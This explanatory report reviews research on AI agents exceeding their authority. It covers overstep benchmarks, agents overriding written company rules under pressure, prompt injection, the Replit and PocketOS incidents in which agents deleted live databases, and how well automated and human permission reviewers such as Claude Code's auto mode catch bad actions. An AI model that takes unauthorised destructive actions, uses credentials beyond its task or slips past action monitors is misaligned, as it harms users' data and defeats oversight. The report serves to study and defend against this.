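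The appendix reports results for 30 of the tasks, which were run three times in every configuration. In 24.3% of the 720 combinations of task and configuration, the agent overstepped at least once in three runs. If each run had carried an independent 19.2% risk, the figure would have been about 47%. Oversteps therefore seem to concentrate in particular combinations, much as the errors in longer jobs cluster. If a firm gives its assistant the same job every night, the assistant may well handle it properly every time, but if it oversteps once, it is likely to do so again.

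Several features of the benchmark limit what can be concluded from the 19.2% rate. Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around situations where agents had already gone wrong, so the rate is probably higher than in everyday work. But they counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance, so they will have missed others. The agents had at most five minutes and 35 turns, which is too short for most of the compaction and memory problems of persistent agents to appear. No permission rule or monitor could block an action, so the result measures how agents behave under instructions alone, not how often a product with other controls would let an overstep through.

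### Whether spelling out the limits helps

If agents overstep because the limits are vague, stating the limits should help. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overeager Coding Agents*, using coding agents whose permission prompts they had switched off. In a typical task, a user casually asks an agent to tidy up a folder that contains rubbish, project files and an old backup with the only copy of some production passwords. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but three of the four products in their example destroyed the backup.

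Researchers wrote two versions of 76 tasks, identical except that one included a statement of what the user had authorised. In Claude Code running GLM-4.6, agents overstepped in 0.0% of tasks with the statement and 17.1% without it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same harness, the rates were 3.9% with the statement and 15.8% without it. This seems to strongly support writing clearer prompts.

The effect was much smaller in a wider test. When Qu and colleagues also varied the wording, files, distractions and other features, removing the statement of authority raised GLM-4.6's overstep rate by only 2.6 percentage points. They say that the 76 tasks came from a hand-picked set that was especially sensitive to the statement, and so give an upper bound on its effect. The 0.0% rate is also uncertain, because no oversteps in 76 tasks is compatible with a true rate of nearly 5%.

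The full benchmark has 500 tasks and about 7,500 runs, with an average overstepping rate of 10.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of tasks in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness that tends to stop and ask whether to continue. In AuthorizationBench, however, the averages for three harnesses, including OpenHands, were between 18.1% and 19.7%. This suggests that a harness's settings matter more than which harness it is, and that a firm shouldn't conclude from a single benchmark that one product is safer.

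The 10.8% isn't an estimate for ordinary coding work either, because Qu and colleagues kept only tasks on which a cautious agent and a reckless one would behave differently. That excluded jobs with nothing to overstep. People checking a sample of 50 runs confirmed 76% of the oversteps that the study's automatic judge had flagged, and all the judge's mistakes involved a single type of task. *SNARE* (2026) reports overstepping on 19.51% of harmless coding requests, but it used scenarios adapted to draw out this behaviour.

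DelegationBench compares what models judge to be right with what they do. Pochampally first showed ten models a proposed action and asked whether an agent should take it or check with the user. He then gave them 48 of the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model checked with the user less often in the tasks than it had judged an agent should. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose checking in 47.5% of its judgments but checked in only 4.2% of its tasks. The tasks differed from the questions in several ways, including that they never mentioned permission, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the gap. The gap still means that a firm can't learn how careful its assistant will be by asking the model about hypothetical cases.

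The same experiments produced the best evidence in favour of prompts. When a written rule determined the right decision, the three models that Pochampally tested were correct 97.3% to 100% of the time, averaged across cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. All six errors were unnecessary questions. On 17 decisions adapted from a retail customer-service benchmark, none of the models attempted an unauthorised action. These were short cases with a clear rule in view, which is about the most favourable situation for a prompt.

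### What users report

Laboratory scenarios can show that a failure exists and what makes it more likely. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied which failures people run into by collecting 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user hadn't expected, and sorted them into 23 categories.

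Ignoring an explicit instruction accounted for 13.0% of these descriptions, second only to continuing to run without making progress. Working outside the task accounted for another 7.5%, and taking consequential actions without asking for 4.2%. The failures in the benchmarks therefore also happen to real users and are common among their complaints.

These percentages are not failure rates, because nobody knows how many tasks the same people delegated without incident. People are also more likely to post about a disaster than about a task that went well, and they may never notice a subtle overstep. Mittal and colleagues confirmed the problem by surveying 73 experienced users, who each read scenarios from five categories and said whether they had experienced anything similar. A category's frequency on Reddit had almost no relation to how many respondents had experienced it.

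The survey has limits. Between 14 and 17 people rated each category, and nearly half of the participants worked in software engineering. Participants were asked only whether a failure had ever happened to them, so someone who saw one overstep in a thousand tasks would give the same answer as someone who sees one every day.

Together, the four studies show that current agents overstep fairly often when a situation tempts them to, and that users notice some of this in real life. We don't know how often it happens per task in ordinary use. Measuring that would require a random sample of real tasks, with the users' instructions and the agents' full trajectories, and people to judge which actions went too far. The companies that run agents are best placed to do this.

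### Prompt injection

Prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions written by an outsider, is difficult to eliminate for the same reason that prompts can't guarantee how a model behaves. Conventional database software can keep commands separate from the data they operate on, so that a customer's name never runs as an instruction. A language model has no such separation. Developers can mark some text as untrusted and train the model to disregard instructions in it, but the text still affects what the model does next.

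An assistant that ignored all outside text would be useless. When a customer emails to change a delivery address, the firm wants the assistant to act on the request. But whether the assistant should fulfil a request may depend on who sent it and what the firm would want, not on the wording. Filters that look for suspicious phrases can therefore miss a harmful message written in a new way, or block an honest customer who happens to write like an attacker.

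Zhang and colleagues recently measured how often injection works. Across the 87 tasks with malicious text, agents took the unauthorised action in 17.6% of runs. The rate was lowest for GPT-5.6 Sol (11.7%) and highest for GLM 5.3 (24.9%). The malicious text was fixed in advance, so these figures are a poor guide to how often an attacker who can watch what fails and try again would succeed. The agents also ran without outside enforcement, and a product that screens incoming text or blocks risky actions might do better.

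A persistent agent that reads a shared inbox gives outsiders many opportunities to influence it. Authority collapse increases the risk, because the agent can copy a claim from a stranger's email into its notes without recording who wrote it.

### How far better prompts and models can go

None of these rates is fixed. A firm can state its limits explicitly, store them where compaction won't rewrite them, and tell the agent to ask before doing anything outside them. Each step has some experimental support and takes little effort. Most of the failures above occurred where the principal hadn't stated a boundary or the harness had discarded it, and people can partly fix both problems.

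Models may be getting better at following instructions too. In Mittal and colleagues' data, failures to follow instructions and agreed plans fell from 31% of reported failures to 21% over 18 months. This share could have fallen just because reports of other failures increased, as reports of wasted time and resources did. But the decline fits Mittal and colleagues' suggestion that models have improved and that users now trust them with larger jobs.

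General progress is unlikely to solve the problem by itself. In AuthorizationBench, the models that completed nearly every task still overstepped, and more reasoning didn't reliably help. Training aimed specifically at staying within instructions might do more. Better prompts can help only with boundaries that someone has already thought of. A user who asks an agent to tidy a folder may not remember that it contains the only copy of a password file, and a user who did remember would probably move the file instead of mentioning it in the prompt.

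A permission rule is better than a prompt for enforcing a simple limit, such as "never delete customer records". Prompts are most valuable for limits that depend on reading and judgement, such as the photo requirement for refunds, because no ordinary permission setting can express them. However, the firm also has the least protection on these limits if the model makes a mistake.

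## Written policies and permission rules

People use the word "policy" for three different things. AI developers have rules about how customers may use their models and how the models should behave. Organisations have internal rules, such as a refund procedure. Software enforces permission rules, such as a block on sending email. All three might forbid an assistant from emailing out customer data, but only a permission rule can stop the email once the model has requested it.

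### What each kind of policy can stop

A developer's usage rules apply to its customers. If a customer breaks them, the developer can close the account, usually after somebody has noticed the misuse. A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, describes how the model itself should act. Developers use these documents in training, which changes what a model is likely to do, much as a prompt does. Because the documents have to suit a huge range of users, they can't include one small firm's rule about refunds.

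Organisations write most of their internal rules for people. *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations* (2025) reports interviews about how software companies get staff to follow their rules on using language models. One manager described circulating the policy and repeating the training every six months. Companies enforced stricter rules with firewalls and by blocking access to outside chatbots. Agents don't attend staff training, so a firm has to put the policy where the agent will read it and depend on the model to apply it.

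A permission rule that blocks refunds above $100 stops a $500 refund regardless of why the model requested it. But the rule covers only what its author described in terms software can check.

*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) describes how teams bury decisions about an agent's authority in prompts, tool descriptions and software settings. Arora and colleagues criticize this practice and propose one written record of which actions the agent may take alone, which it may only propose, and which it may never take. Their hospital agent may read a patient's chart and draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, but may never sign a discharge order. These tiers translate easily into rules that allow an action, ask for approval or block it. Arora and colleagues consulted two experienced practitioners but have not yet tested the scheme on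 real systems.

### Why written rules leave gaps

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what the parties must do in every situation. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued that the goals people give AI systems are incomplete for similar reasons. Nobody can foresee every situation, describing even the foreseeable ones takes effort, and some things that matter are hard to measure or prove.

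They discussed a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If somebody puts a vase in its path, the robot has no reason to avoid it, because the reward covers only boxes. A human mover paid by the box would walk around the vase, since laws, customs and common sense fill the gaps in the mover's contract.

Language models are better placed than that robot because they have learned a lot about customs from human writing, and they often fill gaps sensibly. But when a policy has a gap, the outcome depends on the model's judgement. For example, the firm's rule requires a photo for a refund on a damaged item, but a customer whose parcel arrived empty has no damaged item to photograph. One model might pay the refund and another might refuse it, and both readings of the rule would be defensible.

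Even a complete rule fails if the agent can't see the facts it depends on. In one example from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a user asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The facts that determine whether the engineer may have the files could be in a personnel system or permission database that the assistant never reads. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic each broke the policy in 54 to 59 of 60 such risky cases and made errors in 2 to 8 of 60 safe ones. The deciding facts were hidden on purpose, so a careful person with the same information might also have failed many of the risky cases. The firm would have to show the model the facts or have other software check them before the folder is shared, because a more obedient model would still be missing them.

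### Whether agents follow the rules they read

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025), citing posts by the user, Jason Lemkin, reported that this happened during a "code and action freeze". The agent also had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The freeze evidently didn't remove the agent's ability to change the database, so it could work only if the agent obeyed it.

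*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes delivering a policy from enforcing it. In one of its tests, a support agent handling a service outage had to follow the company's order of remedies rather than issue a refund at once, as a generic agent might. The agents retrieved the current policy in nearly every trial, but the software didn't enforce the order, so compliance still depended on the model.

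Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, tested on a larger scale whether agents follow company rules under pressure. They simulated seven organisations, including a payments company, a university and a regional health system, each with staff, chat messages and 58 to 70 internal documents. In each of 97 scenarios, a user gives an agent an ordinary job that it can't fully complete without breaking a rule, then leaves. One company's finance rules, for example, require two people to approve each payment, and the payment tool shows that only one has. The people who could approve it are away and the agent can't message anyone, so it should leave the payment alone and report back. The tools accept the forbidden command, and a program checks afterwards whether the agent changed anything it shouldn't have.

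In one version of each scenario, the rule appeared only in an internal document that the task pointed to. In another, the user stated the same rule in the instructions. Lee and colleagues also ran each version with and without pressure to finish. With pressure, the system prompt kept the harness's usual instructions about completing tasks, and the user told the agent not to stop until the work was done. If the agent stopped early, the harness sent it back to work up to six times, with reminders labeled as not coming from the user.

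Across 12 openly available models, agents broke the documented rule in an average of 32.2% of runs without pressure and 43.6% with it. When the user had stated the rule, the rates were 4.7% and 8.5%. About half of the extra violations under pressure happened before any reminder, so the initial instructions to finish were enough to cause them.

In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under pressure, the rule's text had appeared in a tool result before the agent first used a work tool. A language model reviewed 98 of these runs and found that in 87 of them the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting. Agents most often cited the user's goal as their reason for overriding a rule. The most common way they did so was to use an exception, such as an emergency option, when its conditions weren't met. Those conditions were in a document, and the tool didn't check them.

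The averages combine two different groups. Without pressure, six models broke documented rules in 50% to 66% of tasks, and the other six in 0.5% to 6.2%. Under pressure, gpt-oss-120b broke them in 89.7% of tasks and GLM 5.3 in 1.0%. But GLM 5.3 had the highest overstepping rate in AuthorizationBench, so a model that follows documented procedures may still overstep in other ways. *SOCpilot* (2026), which tested how models plan responses to security incidents, also found that the same policy text produced different behaviour in different providers' models. A firm therefore has to test a policy with the model it uses.

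Lee and colleagues' results also suggest that repeating the relevant rule when assigning the task is a simple way to improve compliance. In tests without pressure, for instance, Gemma 4 31B broke 66.0% of rules in documents but only 1.5% of those the user had stated. However, the person assigning the task has to know in advance which rule will matter, which may be difficult with dozens of documents.

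These rates are a poor estimate for ordinary work, because the goal conflicted with a rule in every task and nobody was available to answer a question. Lee and colleagues also did not test any of the closed models that many companies use. The agents were under pressure to finish a task, which may affect them differently from pressure to reach a number such as a sales target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes 40 scenarios for studying pressure to reach targets. Each has one version that orders the agent to achieve a result and another that only gives it an incentive to do so.

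### Turning written rules into enforced ones

Regulators and standards bodies have left much of this work to individual organisations. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued SR 26-2, guidance on managing the risks of the models that banks use. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. Banks remain responsible for governing whatever the guidance leaves out, but it contains no instructions for governing agents.

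Standards that cover agents describe what to control but not how to control it. AIUC-1, a certification standard, includes the objective "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions". The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, organises risk work into four functions and also does not specify how to enforce controls. A standard that prescribed particular software would soon be out of date, but someone in each organisation still has to turn the written requirements into rules that software can apply before every action.

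Only some written policies can be turned into rules that software enforces. The system in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) can enforce only policies with objective criteria, and its builders had to pick these out by hand. Software can easily check whether a refund request has a photo attached, but it is much harder to check whether the photo shows real damage or whether the customer caused it.

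Some objective rules don't fit common policy software. Joshi and colleagues note that such software decides only whether to permit an action, while many company rules also attach a duty to a permitted action. For instance, an agent may install a program but must then notify the head of security. Their prototype records the duty with a deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses it. It answers each query in under 10 milliseconds, fast enough to use before every action. So far they support the approach with worked examples, and they are still connecting the prototype to working agent products.

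### When users write their own rules

How well permission rules work depends on the choices people make when they set them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of email, an airport trip and an evening wrap-up. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for the day's tasks. The other 7 went beyond those tasks and included reading the user's bank transactions, buying $12 of travel insurance and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

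One group approved or denied every action. In another, a language model allowed some actions and sent the rest, including all seven oversteps, to the participant. People in the last group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five actions that fit none of these categories ran automatically.

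| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Oversteps blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average approval requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked the fewest oversteps. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who had to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than the model-review group's, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The completion rate for necessary actions stayed high in all three groups.

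The main reason was that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. An "ask" rule blocks nothing by itself, and when the requests arrived, participants approved 66.8% of the oversteps. People who had to approve every action approved only 40.3% of the same oversteps. Tiredness from repeated requests is unlikely to explain the difference, since the people who wrote rules saw fewer requests.

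Selection could explain part of the difference, because the people most opposed to an action may have chosen "never" and so not seen a request. But it can't explain all of it. For a $25 airport lounge pass, 19 of the 31 people who saw a request approved it. Even if the four who saw no request had all refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 32% among people who were asked about every action. Perhaps setting up the rules made people feel protected, but we can't tell from Yan's experiment.

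Yan counted any action beyond the assigned tasks as an overstep, whether or not the user would object. All 31 people who saw a request to call the airport to confirm the flight approved it, and many may have been glad of the offer. The results for private information are more worrying, because no task required it. If all 35 participants had chosen "never", the rule would have blocked all 70 attempts to read it. Only 10 did, and 36 of the attempts went ahead. Participants couldn't have known in advance, though, that no task would need the information.

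The day was scripted, took about 11 minutes and had no real consequences. People managing their own money for months might choose firmer rules or become more careless. Yan also compared complete designs, so the results don't isolate the effect of writing rules. Still, they cast doubt on the assumption that giving people more settings will make them safer. Participants in all three groups said they felt about equally in control.

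Software also has to recognise which actions a rule covers, because strict enforcement doesn't help if the software puts a tool in the wrong category. Yan built a separate program that used a language model to sort tools into categories from their names and descriptions, then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked, and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed.

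### What existing permission systems offer

Better software might make it easier for people to set firm limits. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 systems and found three recurring aims: to demand little work from users, to define rules precisely enough for formal analysis, and to enforce them with software that gives the same answer every time. Twelve systems reduced users' work, eleven defined rules formally and twelve enforced them predictably, but none did all three.

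These aims partly conflict. Most people would like to type "don't share anything personal with shops", but translating that sentence into a precise rule usually takes a language model, which may get it wrong. A formal rule language avoids the translation but takes skill to learn. Michael and Roesner still think a system could achieve all three aims, since some already combine two. They found no system whose designers had proved the enforcement software correct, and only six that clearly let users change or withdraw permissions later.

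The five commercial agents in the survey mostly let users change permissions, but with some limits. Michael and Roesner found no way in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to revoke a session's access to a folder. Codex users could turn automatic review on or off, but only for all tools in a session at once. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, users had to approve every action covered by a permission when it came up and couldn't approve any in advance.

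### The PocketOS deletion

The loss of PocketOS's database on 24 April 2026 shows how a permission can be much broader than the task it was meant for. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, identified the agent as Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, where developers try out changes, when it found a credential didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.

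To do this, the agent looked for an API token, a string of characters that authorizes a program to give commands, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token could also delete storage at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume the agent deleted held the live database.

The agent also had written rules. In the "confession" it wrote when Crane asked for an explanation, it quoted one that forbade destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the rule's wording didn't cover it, even though the rule's purpose was obvious. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training and the conversation, so the confession is weak evidence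 of why the agent acted.

Crane and Railway both have a stake in who is blamed, and they disagree about how far customers could limit a token's access. Crane wrote that customers couldn't limit tokens by operation, environment or resource. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could limit a token to one project and even one environment, but that the token in this case had access to the whole account. He conceded that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

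Both may also be partly right. Apart from a separate system for outside apps, Abdelwahab lists no token limited to one kind of operation, such as changing domains. If PocketOS needed the token for its live site, even a token restricted to the live environment might have been able to delete the live database. A token restricted to staging should have prevented the deletion.

Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive reaching Crane, according to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), which mistakenly describes Cursor as Railway's product. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them. The company then added the same delay to the route the agent had used. This protects customers even when a token's permissions are too broad, without anyone having to work out which deletions are mistakes.

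### What narrow permissions prevent and what they cost

The PocketOS case supports narrow permission rules. A token that could only change domains would have made the deletion impossible, however badly the model misread its task. Narrower permissions would also have prevented many of the violations in Unfinished-Bench. For example, if the payment tool had required a second signature, no agent could have sent the payment through it. Narrow permissions can rule out a whole class of harm, which a better prompt can't do, although some combinations of permitted steps will still be harmful.

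A rule that blocks unwanted actions can also block useful actions of the same kind. In Yan's experiment, a "never" rule for spending would have stopped the unwanted insurance purchase but also the airport ride that the task required. Michael and Roesner describe a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines, which would suit many travellers but not someone who books through a specialist agency. Firms can write narrower rules based on the amount or the recipient, but somebody has to anticipate the cases and revise the rules when the work changes.

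Inconvenience also creates pressure to loosen the rules. Joshi and colleagues cite an account of financial firms that gradually removed confirmation steps from their agents. Some agents ended up with the authority of a high-risk system while their firms still supervised them as they would in a cautious trial, and nobody had decided on the overall change.

Blocking a dangerous action is least disruptive when the agent rarely needs it. An agent that repairs a staging environment almost never has to delete live data, so a firm loses very little by making that impossible. A support assistant that handles refunds all day would lose much of its purpose if it couldn't issue them, so a cap on the refund amount is more realistic.

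## Checking each action before it runs

A refund cap leaves every refund below it to the assistant's judgement. The firm can have a person or a second model check each of these proposed refunds before the harness issues it, when monitoring can still prevent harm.

### From proposed action to decision

When an agent proposes an action, software first applies any permission rules. If these rules don't settle whether the action can run, it goes to a reviewer. A human reviewer allows or blocks the action, and an automated reviewer may do either or ask a person to decide.

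Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a widely used automated version. In auto mode, a second model handles most of the approvals that Claude Code would otherwise request from the user. Some actions that Anthropic considers low-risk, such as reading files, run without review. For the rest, the second model makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block if in doubt. If its first decision is to block, it reviews the same material again, reasoning in writing before it makes a final decision.

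After a block, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness prompts the user for instructions. If the agent is running in a mode with no way to prompt the user, the harness ends the process.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and removed the results because they may contain injected instructions. The reviewer therefore lacks some facts. For example, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job by its number, the reviewer may be unable to tell whose job it was.

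Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### How carefully people review

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to approval requests as they pile up. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle an agent's requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People probably overstate their care in surveys like this.

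Developers who are careful in other ways still seem to approve many agent actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action this way. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

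Some users turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent run all actions without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, so even an attentive person might have approved it.

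### Anthropic's approval study

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts (requests to allow an action), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most proposed commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve those too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To see how people respond to a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the command never ran.

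The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate didn't change. The testers blocked only six commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers weren't protecting their own code, so they had less to lose than most users. The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, though testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Anthropic also didn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in these sessions, which matters because a reviewer can catch more bad commands just by blocking more commands overall.

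Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

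In Yan's experiment, people who judged every action themselves blocked 59.6% of oversteps, much better than 13.6%. But they had only 18 plainly worded requests and no other work to do, while Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding work done. The actions also differed, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

### The automated reviewer's error rates

A reviewer can let a bad action through (a false negative) or block an acceptable one (a false positive). In March, Anthropic reported that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions. Auto mode let through 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

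The 17% is uncertain because it represents only about nine misses out of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. These actions also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any overstep that nobody noticed.

The second, slower decision makes auto mode more convenient but less strict. The quick filter alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. At that rate, it would block about 85 of every 1,000 harmless actions, compared with four when both steps are used. A firm might accept the extra blocks for an agent that can delete live data, but probably not for one that edits documents.

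In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

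### Why an outside test found far more misses

An independent test in April produced a much worse result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete old files and code branches. Each task included similar-looking items that the agent was supposed to leave alone, and an answer key listed the items it was allowed to change. The agent attempted 253 changes, and 142 of them affected something not on the list. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a false negative rate of 81.0%.

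Many of the changes never reached the reviewing model. Of the changes it did review, it blocked 29.7% of the bad ones and 31.9% of the acceptable ones, so its decisions on these tasks were no better than chance.

Ji and colleagues warn that their figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, and the tasks do differ a lot. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that somebody had recognised as going too far, so many of them probably looked dangerous. In the outside test, cancelling an old job could be bad just because it belonged to another user, and the command would look equally routine whoever owned the job.

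The definition of a bad action probably explains even more of the gap. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the 128 tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. The three reviewers missed 54%, 93% and 80% of bad actions respectively. But 132 of the 143 bad actions broke only rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tools' results. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so.

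This finding is hard to reconcile with Ji and colleagues' description of their answer key as a mechanical application of each request's own limits. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the missing limits, the reviewers' miss rates on the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the reviewers blocked fewer acceptable actions. (The starting rates differ from the earlier ones because the reviewers don't always make the same decision twice.) However, the added sentence came from the answer key, so it was more complete than what most users would write.

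Some errors remained even when the limits were stated. In one run, Codex's reviewer approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. A stronger reviewer model didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 5.5 cut Claude Code's misses from 10 of 24 to one, but only because it refused to complete the review and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Wrongly blocked actions in a separate set of 224 also rose, from 23 to 134.

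The added sentence helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When Yang and colleagues included it in the original request, the agents proposed no bad actions in 384 runs. A firm should therefore state the limits of a job before relying on a reviewer to enforce them.

The results for Claude Code's auto mode vary widely with the test:

| Test | What counted as a bad action | Number of bad actions | Share let through |
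|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, August | Clearly dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11% |
| Anthropic, March | Real actions that someone refused or flagged | 52 | 17% |
| Yang and colleagues, November | Changes to items off the answer key's list | 24 | 54% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | Changes to items off the answer key's list | 142 | 81.0% |

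If an agent deletes a colleague's files, the harm is the same whether or not anyone gave the reviewer a rule against it, though it would be unfair to blame the reviewer for missing an unstated rule. The low miss rates on obviously dangerous commands are therefore weak evidence of how often a reviewer will miss routine-looking commands aimed at the wrong target.

### Whether automated review is good enough

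The case for automated review of routine work is strong. It did far better than tired people on clearly dangerous commands, and many users would otherwise have no review at all. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. When a mistake is easy to undo, a reviewer that catches most bad actions and rarely interrupts is a clear improvement.

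The case is much weaker for irreversible actions. Suppose an agent proposes one disastrous command a month. An automated reviewer that blocks 89% of such commands would let one through about every nine months, while human reviewers who block 13.6% would let one through nearly every month. The automated reviewer is far better, but one missed command that deletes the only copy of the firm's customer records would still ruin it. Removing the agent's permission to delete those records would prevent this loss however often the reviewer makes mistakes.

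Willison takes a similar view. He accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

Willison is also cautious about Anthropic's results on prompt injection and wants more independent confirmation. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without auto mode, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. The attacks had also been developed against an older model, and someone who can keep adjusting an attack to the current one might do better.

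Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This is sensible if they review carefully, but Anthropic's study suggests that many won't, especially if the important request arrives after 50 trivial ones.

### When human review works better

People seem to review approval requests better when they get few of them and can see what is at stake. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. A firm could keep requests rare by requiring approval only for irreversible actions. That may not be enough, because Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

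The content of the request matters too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename looks ordinary, so someone who sees only this request has little reason to refuse it.

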